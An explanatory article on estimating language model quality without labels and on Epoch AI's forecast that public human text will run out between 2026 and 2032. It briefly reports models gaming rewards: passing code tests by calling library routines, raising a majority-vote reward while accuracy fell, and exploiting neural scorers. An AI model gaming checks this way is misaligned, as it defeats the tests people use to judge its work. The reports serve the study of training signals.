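# Estimating language model quality without labels, and the forecast that public human text will run out

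## Text, labels and what it means to estimate model quality

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. The usual way to measure its quality is to ask it questions, compare its replies with known answers, and count the correct ones. Label-free estimation tries to judge a model without known answers, for instance by asking it the same question twenty times and seeing how often the replies agree. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024), a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI, forecasts that developers will be training models on roughly all usable public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. If that forecast holds, the need for label-free estimation would grow, because developers who turn to model-written text will need to know which of it to trust.

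### Learning from text

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are often whole short words and sometimes fragments of longer ones. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that a token is about 0.8 of an English word, so an 80,000-word novel is about 100,000 tokens.

In pretraining, the first and by far the largest phase of training, a model processes enormous quantities of text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the actual next token more probable. The loss measures the remaining error. Nobody has to label the text beforehand, because the text already contains the next token. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

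Training sets have grown to trillions of tokens because larger models have needed more text, a pattern described by what researchers call a scaling law. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the loss as a sum of three parts. One part is constant, since no predictor can foresee everything a writer will do. Another shrinks as the parameters increase, and the third shrinks as the training tokens increase. If only the model grows, the part that depends on tokens stays the same, so extra parameters reduce the loss less and less. By their estimates, the best use of a given computing budget requires doubling the tokens whenever the parameters double. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a hundred times the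 computing power would want a model ten times as large and ten times as much text.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that a developer with ten times the computing power build a model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Most large models over the next two years were trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this approach with training a smaller model on more text. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computation as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that this was only one pair of large training runs.

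Their estimates come to about 20 tokens per parameter, with 20.2 billion tokens for a model of one billion parameters and 21.2 trillion for a model of one trillion. This ratio is a rule of thumb. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports that the loss barely changes between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter, while *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts the best ratio at 10 to 12 on two other collections of web text. Many developers deliberately use far more tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* lists Meta's Llama 3-70B (2024) at 214.

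### Learning from checked answers

A newly pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably solve problems. Developers therefore add a second phase, post-training, which uses far less data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 family of open models used 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining and 45 billion for post-training, a ratio of about 130 to one.

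Much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a kind of post-training. For many tasks, a good solution is hard to write out but the result is easy to check. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a developer can then let the model work out its own solution and reward it based on the result.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and a simple program awarded points for a correct final answer and for the required layout. Training then subtracted the group's average score from each solution's score, divided the difference by the group's standard deviation, and used the result to make above-average solutions more probable and below-average ones less probable. If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and score 1 while the rest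 score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the result is +1.73 for each correct solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the average score, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the question. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the whole run.

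The scoring program needs ground-truth labels to compare with the model's answers. A ground-truth label is an answer that a source other than the model being evaluated has established as correct. In a mathematics competition, the label is the official answer, such as 204, and comparing it with the model's number leaves little room for doubt.

For a computer program, the label is a set of tests. For example, a sorting routine that receives 3, 1, 2 must return 1, 2, 3. Tests are weaker evidence, since code can pass them and still not do the job. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that were supposed to write their own low-level code for graphics processors but passed the tests by calling ready-made library routines instead.

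A medical case may have a physician's diagnosis as its label. Writing the label takes an expert's time, and the expert may be mistaken. A model can also name the same disease in different words, so deciding whether its answer matches the label takes judgement. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), which uses expert-written reference answers to train models in many subjects, lists faulty answer matching as one source of error in the reward.

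### Two shortages

A developer can have plenty of text but few labels, or the reverse. A shortage of text means too few tokens to pretrain on, and new writing can relieve it even if nobody has checked the writing for accuracy. A shortage of labels means too few questions with trustworthy answers, which more text alone does not fix. A hospital archive, for example, might hold millions of case notes but confirmed diagnoses for only a fraction of them. Conversely, a computer can generate endless arithmetic puzzles, such as "combine 3, 5 and 7 to make 56", and check any solution immediately, but training on them would teach a model almost nothing about history or law.

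The shortage of labels has its own causes. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, write that human work is expensive and that, as models approach or pass expert level in a field, fewer people can reliably say whether an answer is right. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) likewise addresses complex tasks for which human labels are difficult or impossible to get. DeepSeek could not build a dependable automatic reward for tasks such as writing, so it used human annotation for them and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

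The forecast for 2026 to 2032 concerns text alone. It takes a further argument to get from there to a shortage of labels.

### Four things to estimate

Estimating a model's quality can mean judging one particular answer, estimating the share of a set of questions that the model gets right, finding which of several models is best, or predicting how much a model would gain from further training. The table shows three invented models that each answer four questions ten times. An entry such as "7 ×9" means that nine of the ten replies were 7. A label-free method can use everything in the table except the last column and the last row.

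| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 ×10 | 12 ×7, 14 ×3 | 12 ×6, 9 ×4 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 ×9, 5 ×1 | 7 ×6, 5 ×4 | 5 ×8, 7 ×2 | 7 |
| 3 | 25 ×10 | 25 ×6, 30 ×4 | 25 ×9, 20 ×1 | 30 |
| 4 | 8 ×9, 6 ×1 | 8 ×5, 4 ×4, 6 ×1 | 6 ×7, 8 ×3 | 4 |
| Average share of the most frequent reply | 95% | 60% | 75% | |
| Most frequent reply correct | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | |

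Someone about to act on a single reply needs a way to tell that model's right answers from its wrong ones. In all ten of its replies to each question, Model A answers 12 to question 1, which is right, and 25 to question 3, which is wrong. Its replies don't show which answer is wrong, and comparing them with the other models' replies doesn't help, because 25 is the most common answer from all three models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) defines the goal as giving each answer a confidence score such that, for example, 80% of all the answers scored 0.8 are correct.

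A buyer deciding whether model A is good enough for a job needs only its overall accuracy, and mistakes in judging individual answers can cancel out. If 95% agreement has usually meant about 50% accuracy in similar models, then 50% is the right estimate for A, even though the buyer cannot tell which answers are correct. That relationship has to be learned from labelled results. *Operadic consistency* (2026) fitted a straight line between a consistency score and accuracy on eleven labelled models, then predicted a twelfth model's accuracy from its unlabelled outputs. The prediction was off by about 3 percentage points on average, but the method still needs many labels for the earlier models. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring a margin of error that contains the true accuracy at a stated rate.

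A good estimate of a model's overall performance does not show which individual answers to trust. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that, across 316 prediction tasks built from tables of data, the spread of a model's unlabelled predictions was a strong signal of which tasks it would do well on. Earlier research on which individual predictions to trust had produced mixed results.

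Ranking models is in one way easier than estimating their accuracy, because an error that is the same for every model doesn't change the order. A method that overstated all three accuracies by 30 points would still rank them correctly. An error that varies from model to model can change the order. For example, average agreement ranks A first, C second and B last, although B is as accurate as A and more accurate than C.

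Real models can also be more consistent without being more accurate. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 replies per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with itself 89% of the time, and its most frequent answer was right on 48% of the questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had 82% agreement and 52% accuracy. In a smaller re-run with fixed model versions, the two were equally accurate and GPT-4.1 was again more consistent. Yet within each model, answers with more agreement were somewhat more likely to be right. So agreement can be of some use for judging single answers and still misrank the models. Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, rank models directly. They take three models at a time, have each judge the other two to identify the worst,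 and repeat until they have a ranking. This method doesn't measure how accurate the top model is.

The gain from further training depends on minority replies, which the other estimates can mostly leave out. Models A and B got the same two questions right. On questions 3 and 4, B gave the correct answer four times in ten and A never did, so reinforcement learning with checkable answers could reward some of B's replies on those questions but none of A's. Without labels, nobody can tell that B's four 30s are more useful for this training than A's single 6.

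How a model will respond to post-training is the hardest of the four to predict, even with labels. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that models which solve more problems in at least one of several attempts before reinforcement learning also tend to solve more afterwards. But final performance is easier to predict than improvement, partly because models that start strong tend to finish strong. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) finds that signals available before training captured 54% and 58% of the explainable variation in final accuracy for two base models, but only about half as much of the variation in gains.

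He and colleagues propose an indicator they describe as label-free. They train a model briefly on its own majority votes and measure how long it lasts before the rewards become almost entirely wrong. Across seven models, those that lasted longer gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. The training run uses no labels, but finding the breakdown point requires them, because it is defined as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match the ground-truth rewards.

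### Measuring a model and training it

A developer can use a signal such as agreement to measure a model without changing it. The developer can also use the signal as the reward in reinforcement learning, in place of the missing label. Training then changes the model in whatever way raises the signal, whether or not the model gets more answers right.

Suppose model B is rewarded for every reply that matches its most frequent answer, and training continues until that answer fills all ten replies to each question. Agreement rises from 60% to 100%, so anyone using it to measure quality would report a large improvement, but the number of correct replies falls from 21 out of 40 to 20. Training also removes the 30s and 4s, which a reward based on true answers could have reinforced.

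He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority agreement as the reward. For a while it matched or beat the same model trained on the true answers, but then the reward kept rising while accuracy on separate test problems fell. The evidence that a signal measures quality comes from models that were not trained to score well on it, and the signal may become less reliable after such training. External scoring has the same weakness in a milder form, as the library calls in *TritonRL* show. DeepSeek did not use neural networks to score R1-Zero's answers because it had found that models learn to exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning.

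## How the exhaustion date is calculated

Villalobos and colleagues estimate how much usable public text exists and project how much text the largest training runs will use each year. The exhaustion date is the year in which the projected use reaches the estimated supply. At that point, a developer who wanted a still larger training set would have no more public human text of acceptable quality to add.

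Even large errors in the estimated stock move the date by only a few years, because training sets in the forecast grow by a factor of 2.4 each year. If the actual stock were twice the estimate, the text would last less than ten months longer, and if it were ten times the estimate, about 2.6 years longer.

### Counting the public web

Villalobos and colleagues use Google's index, the collection of pages that its search engine can return, as a stand-in for the public web. To estimate its size, they search for a word whose frequency they know from a large sample of web documents, then scale up from the number of results Google reports. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in the sample and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages.

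They did this with 100 words, from very common to rare. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, the mean was 330 billion, and 95% of the estimates fell between 100 billion and 1,200 billion. That interval reflects how much the estimates vary from word to word, so it leaves out any error that affects all of them equally. The result counts may contain such an error. They came from Google's interface for programmers, and Google's ordinary search page shows counts about half as large for the same words. Using the lower counts would halve the stock and bring the date forward by more than nine months.

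The next two inputs convert pages into tokens. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages from which developers build most open training sets, supplies the average amount of plain text on a page: about 7,000 bytes, with a 95% interval of 6,100 to 8,200. A byte is roughly one English letter, and the count leaves out the code that lays out the page. A token takes up about 4 bytes, with an interval of 2 to 5. The sum is then:

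250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The paper, however, gives a median of 510 trillion for this raw stock, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. These figures come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to show how the results spread. The paper models each input as log-normal, so the true value is as likely to be more than double the median estimate as less than half of it. Simulation alone would not raise the median, because the median of a product of log-normal quantities is the product of their medians.

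The paper doesn't explain the gap, but the most likely cause is that some of the ranges are lopsided. The best guess for a token is 4 bytes, but the middle of a log-normal range from 2 to 5 is the square root of 2 × 5, or about 3.2. The same text contains more tokens if they are shorter, and at 3.2 bytes each the total is about 550 trillion. A curve that compromised between the best guess and the range would give about 510 trillion. The gap equals about two months of growth in training sets, which is small compared with the published interval, whose top is 16 times its bottom. Most of that width comes from the page count, where the top of the range is 12 times the bottom.

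Common Crawl holds pages from about 75 billion distinct web addresses, and the same calculation for those pages gives 130 trillion tokens. Since anyone can download the archive, at least this much public text exists.

The other estimate is based on internet users instead of pages. Villalobos and colleagues calculate from the major online platforms' user statistics that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They scale this amount for other years by the number of internet users, which they model as world population times the share of people online. That share follows an S-shaped curve that passes 50% in 2016. Adding up the years gives 3,100 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 1,900 to 5,200 trillion.

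This second method assumes that the average user writes the same amount every year and that nothing gets deleted. It also counts closed social networks and other text that search engines can't reach, so the paper treats the resulting estimate as an upper bound on the public web. The estimate can't confirm the figure of 510 trillion tokens, but it makes a public web of, say, 10,000 trillion look very unlikely.

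The stock also grows, though nobody knows how fast. The number of internet users rises by 2 to 4% a year, and internet traffic was rising by 24% a year in 2016, but most traffic comes from people reading and watching rather than writing. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade. Perhaps old links break as fast as new pages appear, since studies find that 2 to 16% of links break each year. Google may instead be holding its index to a fixed size by dropping the least useful pages, or the method used to estimate its size may miss growth outside Western countries. Villalobos and colleagues settle on growth of between 0 and 10% a year. Even at 10%, four years of growth would add 46% to the stock, which growing training sets would use up in about five months.

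### From raw stock to effective stock

Much of the web is advertising, duplicated text and machine-generated filler that makes a model worse or adds nothing, so the first adjustment removes it. There is no agreed measure of text quality, so Villalobos and colleagues consider one dataset better than another of similar size if training on it produces a better model. They are 95% certain that developers can use between 10 and 40% of the web's deduplicated text without significantly harming performance.

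Experiments that the paper cites directly support the bottom of that range. Marion and colleagues started with web text that ordinary filters had already cut to 20% of its original size, and they got their best results after discarding half of that, leaving 10% of the original. The top of the range is less secure. The paper also cites RefinedWeb, a filtered web dataset that outperformed collections of books, articles and other selected sources, and states that filtering reduced that dataset by around 30%. Taken literally, this would leave 70%, well above the range's upper limit of 40%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

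The second adjustment counts the gain from training on the same text several times. The model learns less from each extra pass than from the one before. Muennighoff and colleagues measured the gain as the amount of new text that would have produced an equally good model in a single pass. At most, repetition was worth 3 to 15 times the original amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues cut the upper limit to 5, because a gain of 15 would take an impractical number of passes. In 2024, developers usually made one to four passes. Even a fourfold gain needs more than four, because later passes add less than the first, so the adjustment assumes more repetition than was normal.

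For ranges like these, the suitable middle value is again the square root of the product of the two ends. This gives 20% for quality and about 3.9 for repetition:

510 trillion × 0.20 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

The paper uses this figure, 4 × 10¹⁴ (400 trillion) tokens, as its effective stock. Ordinary averages would have given 25% and 4, whose product is 1, so the stock would have stayed at 510 trillion. The effective stock contains only about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text, so the forecast gives the date when developers would want 400 trillion tokens of fresh text but would have to reuse those 100 trillion several times.

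In their web summary of the paper, Villalobos and colleagues put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens instead of 400 trillion. Most of the difference arises because they give the gain from repetition as 2 to 5 times instead of 3 to 5. The geometric mean of 2 and 5 is about 3.2, and 510 trillion × 0.20 × 3.2 is about 320 trillion. Using 300 trillion instead of 400 trillion changes the exhaustion date by about four months.

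The intervals are harder to compare because the summary's 100 to 1,000 trillion is a 90% interval for the effective stock, while the paper's 130 to 2,100 trillion is a 95% interval for the raw stock. Combining the paper's interval with the ranges for quality and repetition, and treating all of them as log-normal, gives a 90% interval of roughly 80 to 1,250 trillion, with a median of 320 trillion. The summary's interval looks like a rounded version of much the same result.

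### Projecting the growth of training sets

Villalobos and colleagues project demand in two ways. The first continues the historical trend. They took about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024 from a database of notable machine-learning models, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training-set size over time. The line rises by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year (95% interval 0.27 to 0.48), so training sets grow by a factor of 2.4 each year (1.9 to 3.0).

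The largest known training sets in 2024 held about 10 to 15 trillion tokens. Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion, in April of that year. From there, growth of 2.4 times a year gives 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, 86 trillion in 2026, 207 trillion in 2027 and 498 trillion in 2028. The trend passes 400 trillion after 3.75 years, in January 2028:

log(400 ÷ 15) ÷ log(2.4) ≈ 3.75 years

The exhaustion date depends on how fast datasets grow. Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, which would bring the date forward to late 2026.

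A trend line takes no account of whether developers will have the computing power to train on so much text. The second projection therefore starts from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. If *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives a training compute *C* of 6 × *N* × *D*. The estimates of Hoffmann and colleagues suggest about 20 tokens per parameter, so *N* is *D* ÷ 20. Substituting this gives *C* = (6/20) × *D*², and therefore:

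*D* = √((20/6) × *C*)

For a run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, the expression under the root is about 1.67 × 10²⁹, and its square root is 4.1 × 10¹⁴, or 410 trillion tokens. This matches the effective stock, which is why Villalobos and colleagues write that a run of this size would use all the available text. The trained model would have about 20 trillion parameters.

The forecast puts the largest training runs of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, at around 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The developers had not disclosed how much text they used, but the formula gives about 13 trillion tokens. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would need a thousand times as much compute and about 32 times as much text, since text grows with the square root of compute. Epoch AI has since estimated that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that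 pace, the text needed would grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year, close to the historical 2.4.

Villalobos and colleagues take their forecast of future compute from Besiroglu and colleagues, who based it on growth between 2010 and 2022. The forecast allows for growth to slow as developers reach limits on chips, electricity and money, although in its most expansive scenarios a single training run costs 1% of the world's economic output. The resulting projection of text use stays close to the historical trend until around 2030 and then flattens.

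### Combining the projections

The authors find the historical trend simpler but think that it conflicts with reasonable assumptions about compute, so they give each projection half the weight. They average the probabilities that the two assign to each possible training-set size, and not the sizes themselves:

*F*(*D*) = ½ × (*F*<sub>historical</sub>(*D*) + *F*<sub>compute</sub>(*D*))

Here *F* is the cumulative probability that the largest training set in a given year is no bigger than *D*. Suppose, with invented figures, that the historical projection gives a 70% chance that training sets will exceed 400 trillion tokens by some year, and the compute projection gives 40%. The mixture gives 55%, because it treats the two projections as equally likely to be right. If they disagree, the mixture keeps the disagreement as extra uncertainty, whereas an average of the two sizes would hide it.

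Comparing this mixture with the effective stock gives a median exhaustion year of 2028. Villalobos and colleagues describe exhaustion by 2032 as very likely in the paper, and give 2026 to 2032 as an 80% interval in the web summary. If the remaining 20% splits evenly, the model gives about a 10% chance of exhaustion before 2026 and about a 10% chance that it happens after 2032 or never.

A hand calculation gives a similar range. With a small effective stock of 100 trillion tokens and fast growth of 3.0 times a year, training sets starting from 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 reach the limit at the beginning of 2026. With 1,000 trillion tokens and growth of 1.9 times a year, they reach it early in 2031. The slowdown in the compute projection can explain why the published range ends later than this, and it helps explain why that range extends four years after the median but only two years before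 it.

### What overtraining changes

The compute projection assumes that developers choose the number of tokens per parameter that gives the best model for the training compute. Overtraining means training a smaller model on more text with the same compute, which makes the model somewhat worse but means it takes less compute to run.

Villalobos and colleagues define fivefold overtraining as training on 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20. Under the formula, this uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute. Training sets grow by about that factor each year, so the text runs out about a year earlier, in 2027.

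It also comes at a lower level of compute. The paper gives about 6 × 10²⁷ operations, but the formula matches that figure to about 320 trillion tokens:

√((100/6) × 6 × 10²⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁴

With overtraining, an effective stock of 400 trillion tokens would run out at about 10²⁸ operations, a fifth of the compute needed to exhaust it without overtraining. The lower figure fits the 300 trillion tokens given in the web summary and used in an appendix on what happens after exhaustion. The paper may have used that smaller stock for the overtraining case. The date is about the same with either stock.

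The choice of fivefold comes from a simple model of a developer's profits. The developer divides a fixed compute budget between training the model, which takes 6 × *N* × *D* operations, and running it for customers, which takes 2 × *N* operations per generated token. Customers buy more tokens if the model is better and fewer if the price is higher. The most profitable amount of overtraining depends on how strongly they respond to quality and price. In one case, a 1% price rise reduces sales by 1.1%, and the developer profits most by training on close to 20 tokens per parameter. In another, the same price rise reduces sales by 2%, and about fivefold overtraining is most profitable. In a third, customers are even more sensitive to both price and quality, and the most profitable amount of overtraining increases with the compute budget, reaching about a hundredfold at 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

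Villalobos and colleagues chose plausible values for these sensitivities rather than measuring them in a market. The profit model therefore shows that heavy overtraining can be profitable, but not how much of it to expect. Hundredfold overtraining would multiply the text needed by ten and, according to the web summary, would have used up the stock by 2025. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was overtrained almost a hundredfold and the 70-billion-parameter version about tenfold. Villalobos and colleagues expect the largest models to be overtrained less, because the extra training costs more as models grow.

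Overtraining also affects the starting point of the trend. Meta trained the larger Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, while the formula gives about 4.6 trillion as the best amount for the compute Meta used. An extrapolation from Llama 3 therefore already includes some overtraining, and moving the resulting date another full year earlier would count part of the effect twice.

### What the date depends on

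The table shows how far the date moves if one input goes from the low end of its range to the high end while the others stay at their middle values. The ranges come from the paper. The shifts assume growth of 2.4 times a year, except in the row that varies the growth rate.

| Input | Range | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 100 to 1,200 billion | 2.8 years |
| Yearly growth of training sets | 1.9 to 3.0 times | 2.3 years |
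| Share of text worth keeping | 10 to 40% | 1.6 years |
| Bytes per token | 2 to 5 | 1.0 year |
| Overtraining | none to fivefold | 0.9 years |
| Gain from repetition | 3 to 5 times | 0.6 years |
| Yearly growth of the web, 2024 to 2028 | 0 to 10% | 0.4 years |
| Plain text per page | 6,100 to 8,200 bytes | 0.3 years |

The page count matters most, although it is estimated indirectly. None of these inputs alone would push the date beyond the early 2030s. For that, the growth of training sets would have to slow sharply or stop, and the historical trend can't be used to predict when that might happen. The compute projection allows for a slowdown caused by a shortage of chips or electricity. The model leaves out the possibility that developers could stop wanting more text because they had found better uses for their computing power.

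The forecast also depends on whether private text counts as available. Villalobos and colleagues estimate very roughly that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about 1,000 trillion tokens and that messaging apps hold a similar amount. Using all of it would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. They doubt that developers will use it, because doing so would gravely violate users' privacy, the text is probably lower in quality than ordinary web pages, and competing companies control different parts of it.

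Paying people to write would not help much either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, or almost 90 trillion tokens, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The forecast roughly converts the world's images to about 300 trillion tokens and its videos to about 1,350 trillion, and treats these amounts as too small to change its conclusion. Under more generous assumptions, which include images and video and allow up to ten passes over the data, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates 400 to 20,000 trillion effective tokens.

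Models could keep improving for a time after developers reach the limit, because developers could add parameters while keeping the training set fixed, the opposite of overtraining. Using the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, Villalobos and colleagues calculate that with a training set of 300 trillion tokens, extra parameters could bring as much improvement as a hundredfold increase in compute would have brought with unlimited text. This would require between a hundred and a thousand times more compute. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that progress could continue this way for three to six years, slowing until it levelled off.

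The authors expect developers to overcome the shortage by training on model-generated text, using other kinds of data, and learning more from each token. As evidence of progress in efficiency, they cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 6.3. Part of that gain comes from using data more efficiently, but they don't know how much. They also acknowledge that their arguments about other sources of data are mostly qualitative. The authors estimate probabilities for the exhaustion date, but not for whether developers will find a way around the shortage.

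## What moves the date earlier or later

In 2022, Epoch AI made its first forecast of when text would run out, and its date for high-quality text was about four years earlier than the present one. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, expected developers to use up high-quality English text, the kind they normally trained language models on, by mid-2024 if training sets kept growing at their historical rate. A second projection, based on future computing power, put the date in early 2024. Low-quality text would last until 2032 on the first projection and 2040 on the second.

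### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

The estimated supply of good text grew for two reasons. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that high-quality text was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers, totaling about 10 trillion tokens. After RefinedWeb outperformed curated sources in 2023, they counted far more web text as good and raised their estimate fivefold. They also began to count repeated training on the same text, which multiplied the estimate by another 2 to 5.

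If we take 3.2 as the middle of that second range, the two changes multiply the stock by 16. Training sets that grow 2.4 times a year take about 3.2 years to grow that much, which moves the date from mid-2024 to late 2027. The revision therefore comes almost entirely from a larger estimate of supply.

The 2022 forecast of demand was about right. The largest training sets passed its estimated supply of 10 trillion tokens of good text almost on schedule, with Llama 3 in April 2024. But developers did not run out, and by 2026 DeepSeek was training on 33 trillion tokens that it described as diverse and high-quality, more than three times that estimate.

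In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues mentioned that developers might learn to extract good text from poor sources, and they called their own assumptions unrealistic. Although they thought the text would probably run out, they put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only about 20%, a figure they got by polling some of Epoch AI's staff.

Newspapers mostly reported the date. When Stanford's annual AI Index reprinted the projections in April 2024, headlines warned that models could run out of new text by the end of that year. But *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) reported that the study's leader did not expect companies to feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade.

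### Training sets since 2024

The 2024 forecast projects that training sets will grow from 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 to 36 trillion a year later and 86 trillion in April 2026. The table compares Llama 3's training set with those of later models for which the developer has published a size or someone has estimated one.

| Model | Year | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 trillion |
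| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | about 15 trillion |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 11.2 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 8.2 trillion |

The figures for 2026 come from the developers' reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Alibaba published the figure for Qwen3. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* gives the stages that add up to the SmolLM3 total. The Kimi K2 figure is an estimate from *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

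Qwen3's training set was exactly on the trend in spring 2025. A year later, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on less than 40% of the text the trend predicted. If 33 trillion tokens is close to the largest training set of 2026 and growth returns to 2.4 times a year, training sets will reach the effective stock of 400 trillion tokens in the first half of 2029. If they keep growing at the average pace between Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 1.5 times a year, they will reach it in 2032 or 2033.

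OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclose little about their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether 33 trillion tokens is close to the largest training set. Any of these companies could be training on 86 trillion tokens today. Most published figures come from developers who release their models openly, and many of those developers have less computing power.

The totals also do not measure distinct human text. A developer who trains twice on the same trillion tokens may report two trillion, and some of the tokens may be model-generated. *A.X K2 Technical Report*, for example, lists instruction-style data among its pretraining sources. Token size varies as well. Motif's tokenizer can merge several words into one token, so its 12.5 trillion tokens correspond to more than 15 trillion in the other tokenizers its developers tested. A difference of 20% moves the exhaustion date by less than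 three months.

A change in model design may have increased the demand for text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 49 billion of 1.6 trillion, or about one in 33. Training compute depends on the parameters in use. Participants in the LessWrong discussion suggest that the best ratio for a model this sparse might be 240 tokens per active parameter, where the 2024 forecast assumes 20. For the same compute, the best training set would then be √12, or about 3.5, times as large, and the text would run out 1.4 years earlier. This is a rough guess, but it is consistent with DeepSeek's use of about 670 tokens per active parameter, which is more than 30 times the forecast's ratio but less than 3 times the suggested one.

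### What GPT-5 implies for demand

OpenAI had used roughly a hundred times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT than for the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that, on that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pretraining. The formula behind the 2024 forecast matches that much compute to 58 trillion tokens of training data.

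Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has not published either figure. Until about September 2024, most developers used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. They then learned to train models to reason at length, and found that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

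Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. It gives the example of a model that would once have needed $200 million of pretraining and now needs $20 million, with about $2 million of post-training in either case. Under the formula, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 1/√10, or about a third, of the text. A one-time cut of that size would delay exhaustion by about 1.3 years, or less if developers overtrained the smaller model.

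Epoch AI did not expect the pause to last. By one estimate, post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate it will soon match pretraining compute, and tripling it will then mean nearly tripling the whole cost. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. But more training compute does not necessarily require more human text. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimated that DeepSeek used only tens of millions of tokens of human-written material to train R1 to reason, from which the model generated trillions of tokens.

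*AI in 2030* also comes closest to revising the forecast. It estimates that training sets have historically grown 2.7 times a year instead of 2.4, which would make the date about five months earlier, but adds that growth in human text may slow as developers turn to reasoning. It keeps the 2024 estimate of the stock, 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, and concludes that the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030. In May 2026, Epoch AI's web summary still gave the original range of 2026 to 2032.

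### Repeating the same text

The forecast's allowance for repetition is based on 2023 experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues. They found that either repeating text or adding computer code could make up for losing as much as 75% of the text. In their formula, an extra pass over the text never makes the model worse.

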